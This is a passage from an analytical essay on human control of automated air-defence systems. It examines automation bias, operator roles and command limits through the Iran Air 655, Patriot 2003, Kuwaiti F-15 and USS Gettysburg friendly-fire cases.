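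They conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because that person may change almost nothing. In their model, an operator who must approve each shot also has the same share as one who can only veto it, as long as time does not matter. Time does matter in most missile defence, because if the operator runs out of time, the system fires under the veto arrangement but not under the approval one.

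A high share does not indicate good control. The operator with the poor machine has the largest share in the table and by far the worst results. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, but an expert who examined each track independently and always agreed with an excellent machine would score zero, despite being able to do the job alone. The measure also averages over many tracks, while the public cares most about the one airliner among them. The measure is most useful to a designer who wants to know whether a planned human check will change any decisions, which depends heavily on whether the operator has evidence that the machine lacks. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Tired or overconfident people could have a smaller or larger share than the model predicts.

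### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. It was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to Bode and Watts, the decision to fire came about four minutes after it first appeared on radar.

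The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), reported that Aegis had performed as designed. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* recounts. Their captain, Will Rogers, launched two missiles at it when it was nine miles away.

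Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the same errors in public, announcing that the aircraft had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 mph, outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 mph, inside the corridor.

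The way Aegis labelled the track is part of the explanation. The ship first gave the airliner the number 4474. The computer then changed it to 4131, to match the number used by another American ship, the frigate Sides, and gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who asked for the height of 4474 after that would have got the height of the landing A-6. The inquiry also found that an operator had picked up a military identification code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and associated it with the airliner.

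The crew's expectations also contributed to the error. After the attack on the Stark, the United States had loosened the rules of engagement in the Gulf, and Crowe told Congress that a captain's first responsibility was to the safety of his ship and crew. The Vincennes crew sent repeated warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostile intent, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on those channels. No senior officer checked the report that the aircraft was descending, although the officer in charge of air defence could have seen on the display that it was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe's judgement that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed.

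The captain of the Sides had the same radar data through a link between the two ships, but did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter. The ship's specialists recognised the aircraft's civilian code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. The Sides did not have Aegis and was not in the middle of the gunboat fight. This comparison is the best evidence that a crew could reach the right answer from the data in the time available, but it cannot separate the effect of the simpler equipment from that of the calmer crew.

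Automation bias does not explain this case well, because the crew believed something that the computer contradicted. Some analysts call this *under-trust*. Bode and Watts instead blame the complexity of the whole system, which required people under stress to find the right number on a screen. Both descriptions fit, but they lead to different remedies. If under-trust were the main problem, the Navy should have taught crews to rely on Aegis, but the Army's later experience with Patriot showed the risk of such training.

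The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon disciplined nobody, but chose to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The Navy then spent seven years researching how people make decisions under such stress, and redesigned the parts of the Aegis display most likely to mislead operators.

### The Patriot friendly-fire cases of 2003

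During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked and destroyed the radar before anyone fired at the jet. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the campaign's 11 Patriot engagements. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but the Army called the result unacceptable.

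In the Tornado case, the battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew appeared to be the target. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired.

The British inquiry, whose findings Bode and Watts quote, traced the label to criteria that were too broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the battery less likely to miss a missile that flies a little oddly, but more likely to mislabel a jet. Someone had made that choice long before the war, and the crew could not see it on the screen.

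The inquiry also cited other contributing factors, including the state of the Tornado's IFF equipment, the battery's IFF procedures, its firing doctrine and training, and the fact that it was operating alone. A battery in contact with other units could have asked whether they also had a missile on radar. This crew had only the system's label and the lack of an IFF reply, which both suggested a threat, though neither was strong evidence.

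The Army already knew about both weaknesses. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board remained "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The Army treated misclassification as a software fault that a technical fix would soon correct, and did not explain it adequately to the crews.

In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot battery was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles. A reporter with the Patriot units described screens full of ballistic missiles that did not exist, and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander responded to one such false track by ordering the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, without intending to fire. In automatic mode, this was enough to launch. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew intended to fire but were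 wrong about the target, so a rule requiring human approval would have addressed only the F/A-18 case.

The crews were poorly prepared to question Patriot's output. After 1991 the Army was so confident in the system that it reduced operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training. The Army's confidence rested partly on official claims that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional inquiry later put the success rate below 9 per cent.

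John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for many years, concluded that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest part. They must notice when the computer is wrong, which happens rarely and without warning, and step in. This requires steady attention, a wide view of the air battle and enough practice to form their own judgement, but automatic operation takes away the practice. Hawley also found few "decision leverage points" at which an operator could influence Patriot's logic once an engagement was under way, and warned against treating the operator as a "warm body" at the console.

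Automating more of the work called for better-trained operators, but the Army had assumed it would reduce the need for training. Hawley thought the changes after 2003 did not fully correct this, because crews received somewhat longer training of much the same kind. A new rule also required crews to get permission from Air Force controllers before firing, which in Hawley's view "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. He accepted that ballistic missile defence is too fast and complicated for people to take part directly in every step, but he objected to expecting unprepared operators to intervene when the system fails.

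### Twenty-eight systems

Bode and Watts investigated whether these accidents were exceptions. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and traced how each had changed through successive upgrades. Since nobody publishes a measure of human control, they judged it indirectly by how quickly a system can respond in automatic mode and how many targets it can track and engage at once.

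Bode and Watts found that automation had grown in small steps. Each upgrade handed another task to the computer, and operators moved from running an engagement to watching one. They describe the remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators do very little most of the time, but at the critical moment they have to understand the machine, the situation and the limits of both. Although no government decided that this was enough human control, Bode and Watts argue that it became acceptable through use and now weakens attempts to agree on a stricter standard.

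This is good evidence that machines can do more than before, and it fits the design of the systems described so far. It is weaker evidence that operators have lost control in practice, because Bode and Watts worked from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry releases, databases and press reports. They acknowledge that they could not watch the systems in operation and did not know the rules of engagement. Armed forces may leave a fast automatic mode unused, as the US Army now does with Patriot's. Some upgrades also give the operator more information, including the Crotale's camera, which Bode and Watts list in their catalogue.

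The detailed cases are all failures, chosen because they were prominent. Nobody publishes an inquiry when an operator overrules a wrong label and an airliner lands safely, so the record doesn't show how often human checks succeed. Each failure had several causes, but officials tended to blame the operator. After Iran shot down Flight 752, one of its generals said that if there had been a mistake, one of his men had made it.

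### People also err without automation

Defenders of automated systems reply that people also shoot down friendly aircraft without automation. Kuwait appeared to provide an example on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, when three US F-15E fighters crashed in a single incident. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which many readers took to mean ground-based missiles. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson about automated systems and discussed the Patriot batteries that Kuwait had bought.

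Within days, the likely explanation had changed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the incident said they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described reports that one such jet had launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records only friendly fire. No inquiry report is public, so the crewed fighter is the best-supported explanation but not an official finding.

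If that explanation is right, the pilot had options that a Patriot crew does not. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, to fly close enough to identify it by sight. Even a missing reply would not justify firing without a hostile act. It is unclear whether the F-15s had their IFF on. The Kuwaitis were under pressure, with Iranian drones and missiles coming in and six American soldiers killed at a Kuwaiti port the day before. The crew of the Vincennes had also been under attack when they mistook an aircraft for the threat they expected.

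In the Kuwaiti case, one pilot acting on a single false belief apparently shot down three aircraft. This undermines a common argument against automation, that software repeats its mistakes while people make theirs one at a time. Software can still repeat an error on a larger scale, because every battery with the same criteria will mislabel the same kind of jet.

Other recent losses are harder to count for or against automation. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). *Downing of U.S.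 F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) also reports the loss as friendly fire. The command has not explained how the targeting went wrong or whether a missile hit the jet, so it is too early to count this case either way.

The reply is correct that taking the computer away would not have saved the F-15s, and that following the computer's data would have saved Flight 655. But a fair comparison needs to count how many friendly aircraft each arrangement shoots at for every hostile one it stops, in similar conditions. There is no figure for fighter pilots comparable to Patriot's two in 11. The reply is a reason to use the machine, but it is little evidence of how much a supervisor adds, because even if machines made fewer mistakes overall, an operator watching one might not catch those that remain.

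### What training and display design can repair

Some of the failures were easy to fix. A display can keep a track's number fixed, or alert the operator prominently when it changes. It can plot height over the past minute as a line, so that operators can see whether an aircraft is climbing without working it out from a column of figures. It can also separate what a sensor measured from what the software inferred. The label "anti-radiation missile" looks like a fact unless the display also shows the grounds for it, such as "fast, descending towards us, no IFF reply, no other unit reports a missile". The operator can then see both why the software chose the label and that no other unit has confirmed it.

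Training can teach crews the specific conditions in which the machine errs, and can include failures often enough that they keep looking for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers were better at noticing the computer's failures when its reliability varied. Instructors can make a simulated system less reliable to keep crews alert, which nobody would do to a real battery. Mackworth also found that attention held up when watchers alternated half an hour on duty with half an hour of rest, which requires enough staff.

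Training and a second operator are only limited remedies for automation bias. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, found that training people about the bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but did not help them notice events that the computer did not flag. Pairs did no better than individuals. A second person at the console therefore adds little if both are looking at the same screen, and is more useful with a different radar or a telephone line to air traffic control.

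Training and display design cannot create more time or evidence. If the only evidence that a track is friendly is a transponder that has failed, no display can reveal it, and the operator must either accept the label or guess. In Douer and Meyer's model, as the machine improves, a sensible operator overrules it less often, gets less practice at doing so, and is more likely to be wrong when they try. Better operators can delay this, but only a separate source of information changes the odds that overruling the machine is correct. If the operator in the worked example had a camera that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, they should trust it over the label whenever the two disagreed.

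Such sources are worth paying for when dealing with crewed aircraft, which are often in view for minutes, and a crew trained to use them might well not have fired on the Tornado and Flight 655. They would make little difference to what an operator can decide about a sea-skimming missile at close range. They would also make little difference to an analyst who has to approve software's proposed targets faster than anyone could check them, although in that case the time limit is usually one that someone has chosen to impose.

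## Operational oversight through limits set beforehand

If a crew will have only a second or two to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, someone has to make most of that decision earlier. Commanders do this through orders, maps, lists and software settings that govern engagements they will not see. Armed forces used many of these controls long before weapons could select their own targets, mainly to stop gun crews from shooting at friendly aircraft. The controls matter more for an automatic weapon, because it applies its limits exactly as set and cannot detect that a situation is unusual unless someone programmed it to check.

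### Orders, maps and settings

Governments and senior headquarters issue *rules of engagement*, which lower commanders can usually tighten but need permission to loosen. A strict rule might let a ship fire only at an aircraft that has committed a hostile act, such as launching a missile. A looser rule would also let it fire at an aircraft that shows hostile intent, for example by approaching fast and ignoring warnings. The looser rule protects the crew better but puts innocent aircraft at more risk. The captain of the Vincennes was under a looser rule, so he could fire at an aircraft that had not attacked anyone.

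A computer cannot directly apply a rule that uses a phrase like "hostile intent". Someone has to translate the phrase into quantities a sensor can measure, such as speed, heading and distance, and the translation may miss much of what the rule was meant to cover.

*Weapons control status* is a simpler order, which a commander can change by radio in a few seconds. American and NATO air defenders use three settings. Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it may also fire at anything it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

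| Track | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as friendly | No | No | No |
| Unidentified, not attacking the unit | No | No | Yes |
| Identified as hostile, not attacking the unit | Only on a direct order | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking the unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A friendly jet with a broken transponder usually belongs in the second row, so it is much safer under "tight" than under "free". Commanders can also choose a different setting for each kind of target, such as "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aircraft. This protects an aircraft only if the crew or the software recognises it as one. Patriot classified the British Tornado as an attacking missile, which put the jet in the last row, where every setting permits firing.

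*Lists of what to defend* set priorities for protection when there is not enough for everything. American planners first draw up a critical asset list, ranked by how important, vulnerable and threatened each asset is. They then work out how many of these the available batteries can protect, and those assets form the defended asset list. The remaining assets have only hardening or camouflage to protect them, if anything. The values that a computer uses to assign interceptors to threats ought to follow from the same priorities.

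*Identification criteria* specify how much evidence a crew needs before calling a track friendly or hostile. Suppose faults leave 5 per cent of friendly aircraft unable to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. If silence alone is enough to make a track hostile, the crew will mislabel one friendly aircraft in 20. Suppose the criteria also require that the track be missing from the data network on which friendly aircraft report their positions, and that 5 per cent of those reports fail too. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only one friendly aircraft in 400 will meet both tests. But a fault in the ship's own receivers can block both signals from every friendly aircraft at once, and the second test then adds no protection.

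*Safe corridors* let a pilot show friendliness by flying in an agreed place. Staffs publish a route for returning aircraft to follow, with a width, a height and a period of validity. At sea, a similar plan sets out how aircraft return to the carrier. A corridor still works when a transponder has failed, but only if the pilot and the crew below have the same map for the same hours. Staffs change the routes from time to time because an enemy could also follow them. Flying inside a corridor does not guarantee safety. Iran Air Flight 655 was inside a civilian corridor when the Vincennes fired on it.

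Limits of area, time and target type reduce the number of things an automatic weapon can encounter. A commander can give such a limit as an order or have it built into the weapon. An order is easy to change, but tired operators can easily forget it. A limit in the software applies whether or not they remember it, but it also prevents the weapon from responding to an attack from an excluded direction.

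*Pre-set automatic responses* specify what a system should do when certain conditions are met. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the crews of Aegis ships write "doctrine statements" for their computers. A statement might cover tracks heading for the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height, and its response can range from preparing a shot for approval to launching a missile unless someone intervenes. Crews prepare several statements in advance and activate the ones that suit the circumstances. A statement that is sensible in mid-ocean could be dangerous near an airport, so a large part of the crew's skill is remembering to switch statements.

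*Delegation of engagement authority* determines who may give permission to fire. A commander who keeps this authority can compare reports from several units, but every request takes time. A one-minute exchange with headquarters would take longer than the 42 seconds the ship in the earlier example had against a subsonic missile. Hawley objected to Patriot's new permission rule for the same reason. Commanders therefore tend to delegate the authority to engage missiles and keep more of the authority to engage aircraft.

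The last instrument is the *power to cancel*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the admiral in an American carrier group acts as "composite warfare commander" and delegates air defence and other tasks to subordinate commanders. The subordinates act on their own initiative and report what they are doing, and the admiral's staff step in only to stop something. Naval officers call this *command by negation*. In American usage, a crew ordered to "cease fire" launches no more missiles but lets those already in flight continue. A crew ordered to "hold fire" must also destroy the missiles in flight if it can.

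Command by negation saves time because nobody waits for permission. But it leaves the senior post in much the same position as an operator on the loop, and further from the radar screen. To stop a mistaken engagement, its staff must hear of it, recognise the mistake and get an order through before the missile arrives.

### A strike on a target the pilot cannot see

In a planned air attack, other people may have decided so much beforehand that the person who releases the weapon has little left to decide. Ekelhof describes such a case in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law blog. An F-16 is to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. It carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to given coordinates.

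Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of collateral damage. The estimate is low as long as the crew take certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander at the operational level have already checked and approved the target.

The pilot then goes through the same six steps as in any engagement, but most of them leave little to decide. The pilot *finds* the target by flying towards the coordinates. *Fixing* it would normally mean confirming what it is, but the pilot cannot see it and relies on the earlier checks and the aircraft's systems. The compound does not move, so there is little to *track*. In the *target* step, the pilot loads the coordinates with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive. Because the risk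 to civilians and friendly troops is low, tactical command may have given the pilot discretion to strike without calling for approval.

To *engage*, the pilot presses the release switch at about the moment the computer indicates, and the bomb then steers itself. The pilot may be able to *assess* only whether the bomb hit, and other units may have to find out later what it destroyed. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses whether the attack is legal.

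This is uncomfortably close to the prompted button-pressing that Roff and Moyes consider inadequate, although the pilot does at least know what the target is supposed to be and what the bomb should do to it. Ekelhof thinks that asking whether this pilot exercises meaningful control may be the wrong question, because control belongs to the whole organisation and many people exercise parts of it at different times, which Ekelhof calls *distributed control*. On this view there may be no single decisive moment, and a debate about the operator and the trigger leaves out the people who chose the target, estimated the damage and set the restrictions.

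This is a convincing description of how air forces work. It also makes it hard to argue that a weapon is unacceptable simply because the last person involved did not see the target, since pilots have long dropped bombs through cloud. It gives less support to automatic weapons that choose their own targets. In the F-16 case, people examined a particular compound, and their findings would probably still be true when the bomb fell. The commander of an automatic defence, by contrast, has approved a type of target and cannot examine the individual objects that will later fit the description.

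Distributed control also allows an early mistake to get past many people. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with JDAMs and killed three people. The bombs hit their planned coordinates. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that analysts had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and had put it at the wrong location. The databases that should have exposed the error did not show the embassy at its current address. The bomber's crew could not realistically have discovered the error from a set of coordinates. Each later check relied on much the same information, so adding people to the chain added less safety than it seemed to.

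Control can be distributed differently in less planned attacks. Ekelhof notes that a pilot on a *dynamic* mission may take off knowing only the area to patrol and then receive targets by radio. The pilot is told only what the attack requires, which sometimes doesn't include the type of target. In other dynamic missions, the pilot must do much more of the legal checking than in the F-16 case. A general rule about what every operator must know would therefore be too strict for the pilot above the clouds or too lenient for one who finds a target alone.

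### Fitting the limits to the weapon

The North Atlantic Council's political guidance for a NATO campaign can include restrictions as well as approved kinds of target, but Ekelhof describes it as often very broad and vague. The joint force commander and the commanders of the land, sea and air forces turn it into specific tasks, passing drafts back and forth, so that staff can trace each target to an objective. Staff do not always manage this, and US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that people absorbed in the daily routine can fall into "blind target servicing", working through a list without asking what the attacks are for.

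Roorda argues that NATO's targeting process can also keep autonomous weapons under human control. Humanitarian law governs people's decisions to attack and the effects of those decisions. According to Roorda, no rule of that law requires the weapon itself to tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether the expected harm is excessive, tasks that critics often say a machine cannot do. Staffs therefore have to know what a given weapon can do and use it only where its abilities are sufficient.

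It would be unlawful to let a munition search a town by itself if it can recognise a large vehicle by its heat but cannot tell an army lorry from a bus. The same munition might be acceptable for an hour on a closed military road where staff have established that no bus has run for a month. Planners can make the distinction for the munition when they examine the target area, match weapons to targets and plan the mission. If they can't find limits that would make its effects predictable enough, they have to choose another weapon.

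Roorda makes a strong legal argument against the claim that every autonomous weapon must be able to reason like a soldier. In practice, the argument depends on how well the staff can predict the weapon's behaviour. This is fairly easy for a bomb that flies to coordinates, but harder for software trained to recognise vehicles from photographs, which may not have included any vehicles covered in snow. Applying the argument also takes much staff work. NATO's process gives planners days for a deliberate attack, whereas a ship may sail into a new threat within hours. A ship's officers can still ask the same questions beforehand about any automatic setting they might need.

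In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on autonomous systems, proposes recording such decisions in an *advance control directive*. A commander would use it to authorise an autonomous system to take certain actions in certain future conditions. Devitt based the idea on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to speak for themselves. Devitt intends control directives for operations too fast for people to follow and for very slow ones, such as a vehicle waiting underwater for months, when nobody could stay attentive and well informed the whole time.

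For a ship's gun, a directive might name the officer who authorises automatic fire, the sea area and hours in which it applies, the speed and height of permitted targets, and the faults that would cancel the authorisation. Listing the faults is particularly useful because a condition that automatic fire ends when IFF fails, for example, would oblige someone to keep checking that IFF works. An investigator could also learn from the directive what the commander knew and accepted at the time.

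The medical comparison is weaker on consent. A patient who fails to foresee something mostly bears the consequences, while a commander who makes the same mistake may kill the crew of an airliner who agreed to nothing. Patients' directives also tend to be too vague to guide a doctor or too specific to fit what happens, and military ones could easily have the same problem. Directives probably work best in situations that vary little, such as missiles approaching over open sea.

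### A drone defence limited by sector and hours

Suppose an air base has a drone defence that can fire by itself. Its sensors pick up 400 harmless tracks a day, including birds, civilian drones and the base's own aircraft, and the software mistakes one harmless track in 1,000 for a threat. If the defence always fires automatically, the expected number of wrong engagements in a 30-day month is

400 × 30 × 0.001 = 12

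Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, more than a third of the defence's targets will be harmless if 20 hostile drones arrive in the same month and it fires at all of them.

The commander now restricts automatic fire to one sector facing the front line, during certain hours of the night. Only 5 per cent of the harmless traffic passes through that sector at those times, so with the same software the expected number of wrong automatic engagements falls to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 a month, or about one every 50 days.

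How much this limit weakens the defence depends on where and when the hostile drones arrive. Suppose the defence stops 90 per cent of the drones it may fire at automatically. Without the limit, two of the 20 hostile drones get through on average. If the commander has chosen the sector well and 14 of the 20 arrive inside it during the permitted hours, an average of 1.4 of those get through, as do the other six if nothing fires at them, making 7.4 in total. If the hostile drones are spread over the sky and the day in the same way as the harmless traffic, only one of the 20 falls within the limits and 19.1 get through, which is barely better than having no defence.

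Most bases would let an operator approve shots outside the sector instead of holding fire there. Assume the operator rejects 80 per cent of the software's wrong labels but, being slower, stops only 60 per cent of the hostile drones.

| Arrangement | Wrong engagements a month | Threats through, 14 of 20 in the sector | Threats through, 1 of 20 in the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic everywhere | 12 | 2 | 2 |
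| Automatic in the sector, no fire elsewhere | 0.6 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Automatic in the sector, operator approval elsewhere | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Operator approval everywhere | 2.4 | 8 | 8 |

Automatic fire in a well-chosen sector stops about four more hostile drones a month than requiring operator approval everywhere, but it also causes about 0.5 more wrong engagements. In a badly chosen sector it stops only 0.3 more drones, with the same increase in wrong engagements. The commander therefore needs good intelligence about the enemy's routes and has to keep updating it, because an enemy who works out the sector and hours will send drones another way.

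The figure of 0.6 wrong engagements a month covers automatic shots only. An operator who approved every label by reflex would allow the other 11.4, bringing the monthly total back to 12. The limit on automatic fire therefore does not remove the need for good tactical oversight in the rest of the sky.

The calculation also assumes that the software makes errors at the same rate everywhere. If the base's own drones return through the sector at night, flying straight at the sensors, the software might misjudge one track in 100 there. The expected number of wrong automatic engagements would then be six a month. Errors may also come in clusters, which an average rate doesn't show. A software update that mislabels one model of drone could produce a year's worth of mistakes in an afternoon.

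Finally, a gull and a helicopter count equally in the table. A commander worried mainly about crewed aircraft could route them away from the sector and forbid automatic fire above a certain height. That could almost eliminate the danger to those aircraft, provided the pilots and the people running the defence are working from the same plan.

### USS Gettysburg

One night in December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 fighters from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ships belonged to the same carrier strike group, which was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other missed a second jet by about 100 feet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

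The Navy published its investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. In naval usage, forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Press accounts of the heavily redacted full report trace the failures from the months before the engagement to the minutes in which it took place.

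The cruiser Gettysburg and the carrier Truman had not practised enough together. The Navy had planned ten days of group training at sea but cut it to two because too few refuelling ships were available, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Air Force Times quotes a member of the group's staff telling investigators that they never had the chance to find that something did not work and try something else.

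The ship's means of recognising friendly aircraft had also been failing for weeks. Its IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, some of which left old information on the display. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that information about these failures did not properly reach higher command, and that the Navy later found the IFF software problem on other types of ship. Both problems affected the ship's ability to recognise friendly aircraft in general, so a second check was a much weaker safeguard than it would have been against one broken transponder.

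The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group, but its officers took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. A plan for the safe return of aircraft existed, but the sailors in the ship's combat information center, the room from which a crew runs a battle, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Planners had also prepared an air-defence briefing that the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved, and not every unit received it.

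The group launched its strikes at about 5 p.m. Universal Time on 21 December. Link 16 then failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles earlier than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that, as the jets came back, the team in the combat information center changed over and the new team did not know that IFF was faulty. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also malfunctioning. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two jets on their way to the carrier appeared as "unknown",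 and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The two launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as an enemy missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

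This officer almost certainly sat on the admiral's staff, one command above the ship. Air Force Times places the delay in the strike group's command, after the legal adviser saw the friendly symbols. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), writing in the naval journal *Proceedings*, likewise place a battle watch captain in the Tactical Flag Command Center, an admiral's command post. Sean Bailey commanded this strike group during the deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

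A strike group still belongs to the tactical level of command, so the battle watch captain could exercise tactical oversight, but from a higher post than the crew who were firing. Command by negation relies on this kind of intervention.

The five minutes also overstate the lost opportunity. The cruiser had launched both missiles by 11:26, so an order given two minutes after the first report would have been too late to prevent either launch. An immediate order might have stopped the second shot, and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators found the admiral should have stepped in to stop it. After that, an order would mainly have helped protect the third jet and anyone behind it. Even a prompt order might not have got through, because calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored that night.

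The failures fall into the following order:

| Failure | When it arose | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Group training cut to two days; seven of 45 days together | Weeks or months before | The crew's grasp of how the group worked |
| Faulty IFF and Link 16, poorly reported to higher command | Weeks before, and still present that night | Identification criteria |
| Strike and air-defence plans not understood on the cruiser | Before the strikes | The plan for returning aircraft |
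| Jets reassigned after an early Houthi response | Hours before | Expectations of who would return, and when |
| Watch change without a warning about IFF | Shortly before | The crew's reasons to doubt the display |
| Reduced radar coverage and faulty airborne radar | Shortly before | Independent information on the tracks |
| Captain's decision to fire | During the engagement | Tactical oversight on the ship |
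| No order to stop for almost five minutes | During the engagement and after it | The higher post's power to cancel |

Most of the table covers problems that arose before anyone fired, but the investigators blamed the captain most. They called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". They believed that several pieces of information showed the jets were friendly, and that people across the group had the information and time to prevent the mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

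They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained the captain, who had "low situational awareness" and a team unable to help. Both findings can be true, because the earlier failures did not force anyone to fire but had removed several ways a tired crew under attack might have caught the error. Investigators who know that a track was a friendly jet will also find the evidence for it more easily than the crew did at the time.

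Operational oversight could have compensated for the broken equipment if the people responsible for oversight had known how bad the equipment was. With a clear report that IFF was unreliable, the group's commanders could have required a voice check with the carrier before any shot along the jets' return route. This rule would have carried a risk, since a real cruise missile might have come from the same direction, but the commanders would have had hours to consider it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame for having "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the group through poor equipment and limited practice. Wikoff's post was well above the strike group, and the decision to send the ships into combat in that condition came long before any track appeared on the cruiser's screens.

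The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says Hodges was relieved of the post, while The Washington Times notes that the departure followed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether it was a dismissal.

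## Approving targets proposed by software

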